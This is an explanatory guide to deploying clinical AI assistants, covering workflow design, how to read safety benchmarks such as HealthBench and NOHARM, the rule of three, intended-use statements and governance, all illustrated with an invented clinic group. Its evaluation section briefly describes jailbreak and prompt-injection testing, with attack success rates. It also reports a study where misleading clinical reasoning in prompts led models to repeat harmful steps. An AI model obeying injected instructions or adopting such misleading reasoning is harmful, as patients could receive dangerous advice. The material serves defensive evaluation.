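# Putting AI assistants into clinical use: workflow design, human oversight and compliance review

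## What clinical AI assistants do and who answers for them

A clinical AI assistant is software that uses a large language model to help clinicians or patients with care tasks such as drafting a letter, summarising a chart, suggesting a treatment or taking a history. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. These models are a form of generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images or sound. Hospitals have adopted generative AI quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found it in 77% of US hospitals in 2025. An earlier survey put the share at 32% in 2024.

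Deployment means using an assistant in the care of real patients, with its settings, users, records and rules. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or practice that puts the assistant into use, not the company that makes it.

### How an assistant produces an answer

The following example and its figures are invented. A group of twelve primary-care clinics wants an assistant that drafts replies to the messages patients send through the group's portal, the secure website where they also see their results. The assistant would produce 400 drafts each working day, about 33 per clinic, and a clinician would have to approve each one before it went to the patient. Later sections follow the group through each step, from reading the safety evaluation to monitoring after launch.

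Suppose a patient of the group writes that her new blood-pressure tablet makes her dizzy and asks whether she can stop taking it. The draft reply depends on the model, its instructions, the parts of her record it receives, and any tools it can use.

The model supplies the language and whatever medical information its training text contained. ECRI, an independent patient-safety organisation, explains in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* that these systems predict sequences of words from learned patterns, without truly understanding context or meaning. This process does not check sentences against the facts before they appear.

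The instructions are a standing text that the vendor or deployer writes and the software sends with every request. They might set the reading level, forbid dose changes, and require the assistant to tell patients with urgent symptoms to phone.

The model receives only the parts of the patient's chart that the surrounding software selects and adds to the request, such as the medication list and the last visit note. If the patient fell last week and the fall is recorded only in a telephone note that the software leaves out, the model will produce the same draft as if she had never fallen. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that link better drafts to the inclusion of the clinician's latest assessment and plan.

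Tools are functions the model can call, such as a search of the hospital's guidelines, a dose calculator or an order form. The most common way to use tools is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first fetches passages from vetted documents and the model then writes its answer from them. Felix Busch, a radiology researcher at the Technical University of Munich, told the trade magazine *24×7* that retrieval helps but can fail without any visible sign. The document library may be out of date, he said, and the model can still mix plausible inventions into what it retrieves.

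### The tasks, in rising order of consequence

Administrative text carries the least risk. Stanford Medicine Children's Health runs an internal chatbot, mainly for non-clinical staff, who have used it around 350,000 times. Keith Morse, the health system's chief medical informatics officer, told Arnett that by far the most common request was to polish or shorten writing. Mistakes in this kind of text mostly waste time, though a wrong fact in a letter asking an insurer to approve a treatment can delay it.

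In ambient documentation, software records the consultation and a model turns the conversation into a structured note for the clinician to correct and sign. In the pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and did not edit 14.9% of the notes at all. The vendor's editing measure covered only 960 of the 7,545 notes, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. A low percentage could mean either good notes or hasty checking. Missed errors also spread, because the next clinician and the next AI assistant will work from the note.

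Text from a draft reply goes to a patient, who may act on it at home. The American Society of Nephrology, in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, traces the broad rollouts of draft replies to a pilot that Epic Systems, the leading US vendor of electronic health records, announced in April 2023. Guo and colleagues found 35 studies of such drafts, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. Raters often judged the drafts as good as clinicians' own replies, or better. In live pilots, however, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Arnett describes an 11-month Stanford study of 61 clinicians in which paediatric clinicians used the draft for about 13% of messages and obstetric clinicians for about 18%. At those rates, the twelve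 invented clinics would send between 52 and 72 of their 400 daily drafts, and staff would write the other replies themselves.

Advice to clinicians can change a diagnosis or a prescription. It falls under clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. The best evidence on its use comes from a study of OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, the platform's monthly active users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions. Many queries were outside the clinician's own field. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical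 topics. Advice is most useful on unfamiliar topics, but clinicians are probably also least able to spot a bad answer there. Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study did not examine patient outcomes.

When a chatbot talks with patients, no clinician reviews its output before they rely on it. A deployer's own chatbot will also reach people who already use public ones. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* cites two 2026 surveys by the health-policy organisation KFF. In one, 29% of patients used AI to find health information, up from 17% two years earlier. In the other, 42% of those who used AI to learn about their health did not follow up with a professional, so a deployer should not count on patients to check what a chatbot tells them.

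The last step is "agentic" AI, software that acts without case-by-case approval, for example by renewing a prescription or booking a test. Pennic (2025), in *Why Hospitals Are Choosing Efficiency Over 'Agentic' AI Hype in 2025*, reports that the research firm KLAS found just one organisation using it among those it interviewed. That count dates from December 2025 and may well be too low by now. Human oversight covers any arrangement that lets a person understand, correct, refuse or stop what the assistant does. The twelve clinics plan prior review, in which a clinician approves each output before it takes effect. Prior review isn't possible when the software acts alone, which leaves live supervision, in which a clinician watches and can interrupt, or retrospective audit, in which a sample of outputs is checked afterwards.

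### How widespread the use is

Three American surveys report the share of respondents using AI for each task. Richwine and colleagues used answers from 2,203 hospitals, collected between April and October 2025. *Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems* (Asser, 2026) reports a survey of 120 health systems by the research firm Eliciting Insights. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association (AMA) asked physicians in January and February 2026 which uses they had brought into their own practice.

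| Task | Hospitals, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) | Health systems, 2026 (Asser) | Physicians, 2026 (AMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 73% | 68% | 28% (includes billing codes and charts) |
| Decision support | 54% (includes older predictive software) | – | 17% (help with diagnosis) |
| Billing codes | 45% | 36% | – |
| Draft replies to patients | 42% | 36% | 19% |
| Chatbot for patients | 32% | – | – |

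The hospital column counts a hospital as a user if the tool is running anywhere in the building, while the physician column counts only physicians who work with it. For draft replies, the figures are 42% of hospitals, 19% of physicians, and 13% to 18% of messages in the Stanford study. These figures cover different populations and can't be multiplied together, but they show that a hospital's adoption of the tool is a poor guide to how many patients receive a drafted reply. The hospital survey also leaves out free-standing practices like the twelve clinics.

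The AMA's headline figure of 81% combines the 72% of physicians who use at least one AI application with the 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered. The 72% is the better measure of use, though it is self-reported. Use also seems to be growing more habitual. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November survey in which more than half of physicians used AI daily. The survey comes from Doximity, an online network for physicians that offers its own AI tools.

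### Why ECRI put chatbot misuse first

Misuse of AI chatbots heads the 2026 edition of ECRI's yearly list of ten health technology hazards. ECRI is concerned about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which clinicians and patients increasingly use even though nobody has validated them for healthcare and regulators do not treat them as medical devices. These chatbots also give wrong answers in the same expert tone as right ones. In one test, ECRI asked a chatbot whether staff could place an electrosurgical return electrode, a pad that carries current away from the patient during an operation, over the shoulder blade. The chatbot answered that they could, although this placement would put the patient at risk of burns.

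The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that ECRI deliberately left out chatbots made for health use and ranked hazards by urgency, which need not match how often or how badly they hurt people. The ranking therefore doesn't assess drafting tools inside record systems. It is more relevant to what staff do when they have no approved tool or prefer a public one. Doctors outside the United States also use general tools. In *भारत में 48% डॉक्टर कर रहे AI का इस्तेमाल*, Singh reports from a 2026 survey by the publisher Elsevier that 48% of doctors in India use AI, and that among these users general tools (54%) are about twice as common as clinical ones (26%).

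### Who controls what

The patient with the dizzy spells will deal with one clinician, but several parties helped produce the reply she receives. The model developer decided what the model learned, which requests it declines and when a new version replaces the old. OpenAI is the developer behind the internal chatbots at both Stanford Medicine Children's Health and Boston Children's Hospital. The product vendor built the drafting tool around the model and chose which parts of the chart the model receives. For portal messages, the vendor is usually the supplier of the electronic health record. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals that generate such messages use only that supplier's tool. For patient-facing chatbots, 83% rely only on other sources.

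The deployer decides whether to turn the tool on, for which messages, who reviews the drafts and how much time reviewers get. It should also define the intended use in writing, including what the assistant does, for whom and on which patients, and which uses are prohibited. The deployer is also responsible for training, and there is room for more of it, since 27% of physicians in the AMA survey had received no AI training from any source.

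The clinician can edit, discard or approve the draft. In the twelve clinics, that clinician may often be a nurse, since KLAS Research finds that nurses use AI more for patient messages while physicians lean towards visit notes. The patient decides what to disclose and whether to follow the reply. The regulator decides, based partly on a product's intended use, whether it counts as a medical device and what evidence its maker must show.

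Patients expect a human to review the AI's work. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 US adults, 53% were open to AI explaining lab results if a human did a final review, and only 8% were open to AI doing it alone.

Boston Children's Hospital tells its staff that the clinician is responsible for any care decision, according to Sarah Lindenauer, who directs innovation strategy there and spoke to Arnett. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care*, agree that clinicians remain legally and ethically accountable, but argue that responsibility in practice is shared among clinicians, institutions and designers, and cannot plausibly rest on individual vigilance. Their argument is conceptual and not backed by data, but I find it persuasive because the clinician who approves an AI draft typically didn't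 choose the model, the instructions or the records used to produce it. Physicians appear to be concerned about their liability. Those in the AMA survey ranked clear liability frameworks highest among seven regulatory measures that might raise their trust in AI.

This division of control also means that the safety of a model and the safety of care have to be judged separately. A model is safe if, given a message and a chart, it rarely produces harmful text. A safety evaluation, which tests a model's behaviour outside routine care on set questions, simulated conversations or deliberate attacks, can support that claim within limits. The safety of care concerns what happens to patients, which also depends on the clinical workflow: the order in which people and systems carry out a piece of care, who sees what and when, and who acts on it. The model might produce a sound draft that asks the dizzy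 patient to telephone the clinic the same day, but the draft might then wait in a queue over the weekend. Or the model might miss her fall because the software never passed on the note, and a hurried clinician might approve the reply out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. A mediocre model, however, may do little harm where reviewers have the time and information to catch its errors. ECRI's list for 2026 has a separate entry, ranked ninth, for technology implementations that prompt unsafe clinical workflows.

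## What a safety evaluation shows and what it leaves open

The twelve clinics will probably first see a safety evaluation as a score beside a model's name in a vendor's evidence pack. The score's meaning depends on the type of test, which could involve exam questions, conversations graded against physicians' criteria, counts of harmful recommendations, or deliberate attacks. Developers publish many such results in system cards, the safety reports they issue with a new model.

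### Exam questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can use it to compare models. The oldest medical benchmarks use exam questions and score models by the percentage they answer correctly. Google's Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% on one of them, MedQA, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on grading harm in medical answers. Exam-style tests have since become much less useful for distinguishing between strong models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that screened 388 medical benchmarks and re-ran eight, dropped three tests of medical knowledge because scores had bunched near the top.

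A high exam score is weak evidence that a model will handle patients' portal messages well, because exam questions usually include the facts needed to answer them, and worried patients often leave some of those facts out. A low score is still a good reason to reject a model.

### Conversations graded against a rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is closer to the clinics' task. It has 5,000 health conversations, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries worked on it. Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model under test writes the reply. A second model, GPT-4.1, then checks the reply against a rubric of criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that the score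 is the total for the criteria met compared with the maximum possible.

An invented rubric for the patient whose blood-pressure tablet makes her dizzy gives 10 points for asking whether she has fallen, 6 for telling her not to stop the tablet before speaking to the clinic, and 4 for plain language. A friendly reply that earns the 6 and the 4 but never mentions falls scores 50%, and so does a reply that asks about falls but uses jargon and omits the warning about stopping the tablet. The clinics would need to know which criteria each reply missed, as well as its total score.

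The grading seems reasonable on average. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship model, scores 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench. Astra scores 36.6 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria that at least two physicians validated. A vendor could truthfully quote any of the three scores. OpenAI believes the main test is close to a "noise ceiling", above which differences in scores mostly reflect random variation in the test. GPT-5.5, an older model, scores less than two points below Astra. *InclusionMed* left HealthBench out of its index because the benchmark barely separated the models.

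OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases in which the user is a clinician. Astra scores 64.7. The cases are harder than ordinary work, so this score doesn't mean that a third of its ordinary answers fail. According to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, about a third of the cases came from physicians who were trying to find the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. Physicians who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. OpenAI built this test and ran its own models on it, so independent researchers need to repeat the comparison.

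Longer answers can score higher on HealthBench Professional, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the penalty lowers its raw score from 68.2 to 64.7. An answer of that length is roughly 500 words, far more than most patients would want in a portal reply.

Component scores can be more useful than the total. *InclusionMed* broke down HealthBench Professional scores for the ten models that led its index. The median was 69.1 for patient communication, 53.0 for treatment planning, 48.8 for safety and ethics, and 47.0 for medical calculation. A reply to the dizzy patient involves both communication and a treatment decision, and the models scored noticeably lower on treatment planning.

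### Counting harmful recommendations

A rubric score can bury one dangerous omission under several good points. The NOHARM benchmark counts potential harms directly. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, started from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. They chose 100 cases across ten specialties and listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in them. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9:

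- An action rated 7 or more belongs in the answer, and leaving it out is a harm of omission.
- An action rated 3 or less does not belong, and recommending it is a harm of commission.
- A rating of 1 or 9 marks the potential harm as severe, but only if all three physicians gave it that severity.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the dose, with extra medication beforehand. Both answers read fluently, but Gemini's was weaker under the case rubric.

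Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that retrieve from medical sources, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard for a clinician to catch when reviewing a draft before use because the draft doesn't show what is missing.

Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. That comparison is fair for a patient who would otherwise wait weeks for a specialist, but not for one whose own clinician would have replied the same day. The clinics can't reliably estimate harm by multiplying 2.9% by their 400 drafts, because the automatic grader often counts an action as omitted if the answer only implies it. Wu and colleagues also warn that the rates describe a selected set of cases,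 not events in real care.

Omission is also the main weakness of AI models on long medical records. *MLCR-AA*, from Artificial Analysis, tests reasoning over fragmented files like those insurance reviewers read. The best accuracy score is 98.9%, but the best completeness score is 64.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 does best on the two combined, with a pass rate of 43.9%.

### Attacks and simulated users

In adversarial testing, people or other models try to make the model misbehave. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around the model's refusals. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, and it matters more to the clinics because every portal message comes from outside. Gray Swan, a testing company, ran 1,810 such attacks on Astra. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6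 Sol. The attacks covered coding, computer use and tool use, so the results are only a rough guide to the risk for a drafting tool that can read a chart but not act on it.

The health parts of a system card also cover conversations with simulated users. OpenAI runs extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its safety policies. A message that complies with those policies can still be poor clinical advice. OpenAI also chose cases that its earlier models handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

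A deployer should note the date of any card it relies on. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench figures on September 22 after finding that the tests were misconfigured. Vellum, a software vendor, had listed a HealthBench Professional score of 63.4 in its account of the launch.

### Different tests, different leaders

The choice of test changes which model looks best. Artificial Analysis combines several tests in its *Healthcare & Medical Index*, and *InclusionMed* averages the scores from five, including HealthBench Professional.

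| Test | Best score | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (OpenAI, own models only) | 64.7, GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 |
| Healthcare & Medical Index (Artificial Analysis) | 61, Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 |
| InclusionMed Index (*InclusionMed*) | 49.1, Gemini 4 Argon | 45.1 |
| Long medical records (Artificial Analysis) | 43.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.7% |

None of these tests is mainly about portal messages. A deployer can use them to shortlist models, but the differences between closely ranked models are too small to support much more than that.

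### What "it scored well, so it is safe here" assumes

The inference from a good score to safe use in the twelve clinics needs at least five premises:

1. The clinics' patients and records resemble those in the test.
2. The clinics will run the same version with the same settings.
3. People will ask and read as the test assumes.
4. Rare harms would have appeared in the test.
5. Better answers lead to better outcomes for patients.

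Each can fail while the score stays perfectly accurate.

### Patients, records, versions and settings

The patients in a safety benchmark may well not resemble a clinic's own. *InclusionMed* could identify a country or region for 338 of the 1,034 tasks in its five benchmarks, and 318 of those were American. None of the five mainly tests help for patients and the public. A clinic in Leeds or Nairobi therefore learns little from them about how an assistant would serve its own population, and even an American clinic learns little about how one would perform on its patient portal.

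Real records also differ from the test cases. Wu and colleagues added clarifying details to their cases to make them answerable, and acknowledge that this may have raised the scores. Portal messages don't come with those added details. The researchers also made ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the advice, such as by adding an item of medical history. Every model did worse on the variants, and real charts are full of such details.

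The version and settings used in an evaluation can change its results considerably. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on HealthBench Professional as a bare model and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors. That difference of about 11 points is larger than the gap between many rival models. Instructions also affect results, sometimes in unexpected ways. When Wu and colleagues asked for complete answers, general models improved but the clinical tools got worse.

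Some products switch models partway through a conversation. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes "fallbacks", in which the system passes a biology-related query to a less capable model. These affected some everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. An update on August 7 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing, but the product's name stayed the same. A test run in July could therefore have covered a different mix of models from the one a user had in September.

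Developers also choose settings to suit the purpose of each test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* reports safety results at the lowest reasoning setting, which most users get, and capability results at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but a deployer who combines the two results describes a configuration that nobody tested. A newer version is also not always better. Vellum lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 56.6 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 60.9 for Fable 5.

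### How people ask and read

Most tests give the model a well-formed question and grade its reply. A study by Bean and colleagues, led from the Oxford Internet Institute and published in February 2026, also tested members of the public using the models. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, calls it the largest user study so far of chatbots giving the public medical advice. The researchers gave each of 1,298 UK adults one of ten medical scenarios, including a common cold and gallstones. This let them compare how well the models did alone and how well people did with a model's help.

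The models alone did much better than people using them. A person has to decide which symptoms to mention and then pick out the important part of the answer. A test that supplies the whole scenario and grades the text skips both steps. The participants were acting out a scenario and were not ill, so the gap could be larger or smaller in real life. Testing with users is still the most relevant kind of evidence for a patient-facing chatbot, and a HealthBench score cannot replace it.

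The clinics' tool is less exposed, because a clinician reads the draft first. But clinicians also shape what the model produces. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), researchers added misleading clinical reasoning to the prompt. Diagnostic accuracy fell, and the models repeated harmful next steps that the reasoning had suggested. Keeping only the steps that recurred across several runs of a model reduced the problem for every model. In 10 of 21 models, this filter would have removed all the recommendations that could cause death. If a nurse at one of the clinics has written "probably anxiety" in the chart, the draft to the dizzy patient may well attribute the dizziness to anxiety too.

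### Rare harms and the rule of three

Suppose the vendor reports that 300 test drafts contained no harmful output. We can calculate which rates of harmful output this result rules out, but the true rate could still be above zero.

Let *p* be the true probability that a draft is harmful. If the drafts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

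(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean drafts, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. At the invented group's 400 drafts a day, the result is compatible with an average of up to 4 harmful drafts daily, before any clinician reviews them. The true figure may be far lower, but this test can't show whether it is. The vendor would need 1,200 clean cases to lower the bound to one harmful draft a day, and 24,000 to lower it to one in a month of 20 working days.

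The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble real ones, as they would if they were drawn at random from the clinics' own messages. If all 300 drafts answered simple refill requests, the 1% bound applies only to refill requests, and the test gives no bound for messages about chest pain.

The simple rule also assumes that test items are independent, but variants of the same case are not. NOHARM has 1,100 items, made up of 100 cases in 11 versions each, and Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 between results on the same case. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of versions per case and *r* is the correlation, which leaves the equivalent of about 116 to 183 independent cases. If there were no failures on all 1,100 items, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be roughly 1.6% to 2.6%, compared with 0.3% under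 the simple rule.

Finally, the grader has to recognise harm. If it catches only 80% of harmful drafts (an invented figure), the upper bound on the rate of harmful drafts after 300 clean results rises from 1% to 1.25%, or 5 drafts a day.

The same model can also answer the same question well once and badly the next time, which an average score hides. TechRound reports that when HealthBench's makers put each question to a 2025 model 16 times, the worst score could be a third below the average. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), where models carry out tasks inside a test copy of a health record, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt but fewer than one in three consistently over three runs. A deployer should ask for the spread of scores as well as the mean, because the patient gets only one draft.

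### From better answers to better outcomes

Even reliably good answers help only if clinicians use them. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote management plans for NOHARM cases, some with conventional resources and some with GPT-5.4 available. The plans were better with AI but still scored below those of leading models working alone, largely because physicians left out appropriate recommendations that the model had given them. Those who used the assistant sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case. If they had adopted everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than the ones they wrote and higher than the assistant as they used it.

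Adopting every suggestion would be a bad rule in practice, because some may be wrong and automation bias makes wrong advice easy to accept. Still, the finding shows that a model's score does not measure how well the team using it performs. Earlier trials suggest the same. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone.

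These experiments end with a written plan, so they don't show whether patients fare better, such as whether the dizzy patient falls again. Answering that requires studies in live care, such as the Kenyan trial and the Boston study of Google's diagnostic system AMIE, which both belong with the staged introduction of an assistant.

### What more testing can settle

Many of these gaps come from poor tests, and better tests would close them.

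A local test set gives the most evidence for the least money. The clinics could draw 300 of last year's messages at random, remove the names, and have the vendor's product draft replies from the same parts of the chart it would receive in use. Their own clinicians would write the criteria. This would settle the premise about version and settings, at least until the next update, and most of the premise about patients and records. The clinics should test the product rather than the underlying model. The clinical products that Wu and colleagues tested both by hand and through a programming interface all scored lower by hand, although the dates of the two tests differed.

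Larger samples lower the upper bound on the rate of rare harms, but they take longer to grade. A model can easily produce 24,000 drafts, but clinicians would need 800 hours to grade them at a hypothetical two minutes each. Automatic graders help if the task is narrow. The NOHARM grader, which matches an answer against a list of rated actions, agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Models that give overall scores are much less reliable. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which their agreement on absolute scores was 0.04, hardly better than chance. A deployer that wants to automate its grading should therefore write the list of rated actions first.

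Simulated users can make an evaluation's assumptions about how people ask questions more realistic. A simulated patient can be vague, change the subject or mention a fall only in the fourth message, and OpenAI's conversations of this kind are meant to find failures that a single reply would not reveal. But the simulated patient is also a model, based on someone's assumptions about how patients write, and only a comparison with real people can show whether those assumptions are right. The clinics can test how their own nurses and doctors read drafts by rehearsing before launch, though staff who know they are in a rehearsal will probably read more carefully than they would on a busy day.

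Testing outside clinical care cannot show how an AI assistant will affect patient outcomes or how reliance on it will change. Yang and Xu argue that expectations and working habits adapt as a tool becomes routine, so a reviewer's behaviour in the first week may not predict their behaviour in the sixth month.

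## Defining the permitted use and listing the hazards

Before the clinics can draw a local test set, someone has to decide which messages the assistant will answer. The intended-use statement records that decision. The clinics also need the statement for their hazard log, the list they maintain of ways the system could harm patients, because they can't list those harms without knowing what staff may use the assistant for.

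### Writing the intended-use statement

A first attempt by the invented group might read: "The assistant helps staff respond to patients more efficiently." Almost nothing would break that rule. A receptionist could have the assistant answer a message about chest pain, a nurse could ask it for a child's dose of paracetamol, and both would be responding to patients more efficiently. A usable statement lets a new member of staff decide, for any message, whether the assistant may draft the reply. This one is also invented:

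| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Draft a reply, in plain English, to one portal message. A clinician edits, approves or discards it. |
| Users | Doctors and registered nurses at the twelve clinics who have finished the training. Reception staff may not approve drafts. |
| Patients and messages included | Adults writing about their own care: repeat prescriptions, appointments, results a clinician has already reviewed, and possible side effects of a medicine the group prescribed. |
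| Excluded | Patients under 18, pregnant patients, messages a relative sends, and any message that mentions emergency symptoms, self-harm or abuse. |
| Data it may read | The message thread, medication and allergy lists, a year of results, and notes from the last three visits. No other patient's chart. |
| Actions | Place a draft in the reviewer's queue. It may not send, order, book, or change the record. |
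| Forbidden uses | Stating or changing a dose, suggesting a new diagnosis, ranking messages by urgency, and answering staff's own clinical questions. |

Each exclusion needs someone or something to apply it. The software can check a date of birth or recognise a relative's account, but it will have more trouble catching a mention of chest tightness at the end of a prescription request. The clinics should therefore write beside each exclusion how they will enforce it, and assume that any exclusion that relies on staff remembering it will sometimes fail.

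Limiting the assistant's actions also limits the harm from prompt injection, because an assistant that cannot send a reply or order a drug can at worst write a bad draft. The list of forbidden uses should be based on what staff will be tempted to do. For example, if the assistant has a free-text box, someone will be tempted to type in a clinical question.

### Who decides, and who can stop the assistant

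A vendor can suggest wording, but the deployer has to approve it and answer for it. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025, gives guidance on how to organise this. It comes from the Joint Commission, a US non-profit that accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US membership group of health systems, patient advocates, academics and technology companies. The guidance calls for a formal governance structure led by a named person with technology expertise. Its members could represent executive leadership, compliance and ethics, IT, incident reporting, clinical operations, privacy and security, and the affected staff and patients. They should report regularly to the organisation's board.

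This can be an existing committee. AMA's *Governance for AI* also lets a health system choose between creating a new structure and widening the remit of an existing technology committee. The twelve clinics could add a patient and the records-system manager to their quality committee. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for community health centres, notes that these centres have small compliance teams, high staff turnover and little bargaining power with vendors. It suggests starting with a governance lead, a cross-functional committee, a standard intake form for new tools, and defined routes for escalating or overriding a decision.

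The committee should be able to refuse a use, attach conditions to it and withdraw approval later, but it should not have to review everything. Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet (2026), who study generative AI governance across industries, describe a firm whose review committees met on fixed dates, so low-risk proposals waited as long as high-risk ones. The firm also spent close to a year writing a policy that was out of date when finished. Another organisation, in a highly regulated field, sent only high-risk proposals to the full committee and let teams go ahead with low-risk ones on approved tools. For the clinics, a change to the wording of appointment reminders could go straight to the governance lead, while adding pregnant patients would need committee review.

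Between meetings, a clinical owner is responsible for the assistant. The owner keeps the intended-use statement current, maintains the hazard log and hears staff complaints. A doctor or nurse who answers portal messages every week would suit the role better than a manager who sees only the monthly figures.

The guidance does not specify who may switch a tool off. The clinics should name one person on each working day who can do so immediately, without a meeting, and should require the committee's agreement to switch it back on. An unnecessary shutdown would add little work, since at the rates in the Stanford study, a day without drafts would leave each clinic with only about four to six more replies to write. The person on duty also needs to know when to act. *Clinical Domain*, a book chapter for leaders of academic medical centres, advises them to set performance thresholds before launch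 and to decide how to respond to a breach, for example by suspending the tool, escalating to the vendor or retiring the tool.

### The rest of the guidance, and the certificate

Governance is one of seven elements in the guidance. The others concern privacy and openness with patients, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Several of the requests are quite concrete:

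- Hospitals should tell patients when AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent where relevant.
- They should check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that handle paperwork.
- They should record AI-related harm and near misses in their existing incident systems, and share details without names through an independent body.

Joint Commission and CHAI call the document initial and high-level. It sets no maximum error rate or minimum test size, so a hospital could follow all of it and still approve a poor tool. CHAI (2026) added more detail on May 27, 2026, when it released governance playbooks in eight domains, with input from more than 100 healthcare organisations, including community health centres.

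A voluntary Joint Commission certification followed within days. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, points out that it assesses an organisation's governance, not its products or whether particular uses are appropriate. Certification therefore wouldn't establish whether drafting replies about side effects is a good idea for the twelve clinics. It is also unclear whether they could apply. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, any healthcare organisation may apply, accredited or not, whereas 24x7 describes a programme for hospitals, critical access hospitals (small rural ones) and health systems.

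Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest health network in New Jersey, announced on July 29 that it was the first network to earn the certificate. The announcement lists the areas the Joint Commission reviewed, including oversight and staff training, but gives no error rates or patient outcomes for any of the network's tools.

### Risk tiers

A committee that reviews some uses more closely than others needs a rule for deciding which uses get close review. In a comment in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) sort uses of language models into four tiers by the harm an error could cause.

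| Tier | What puts a use there | Examples | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Errors are unlikely to harm patients | Patient education, scheduling, billing queries | Local procedures, approved prompts, human sign-off before anything goes outside |
| Moderate | Output informs clinical work but does not determine treatment | Record summaries, symptom checkers, drug information, draft referrals | A clinician's confirmation of each output, training on automation bias, audit logs, periodic review |
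| High | Output directly influences important decisions and outcomes | Treatment recommendations, discharge summaries, automated replies to portal messages about care plans | Formal clinical validation, a defined intended use, multidisciplinary approval, continuous monitoring, control of model updates, regulatory assessment where applicable |
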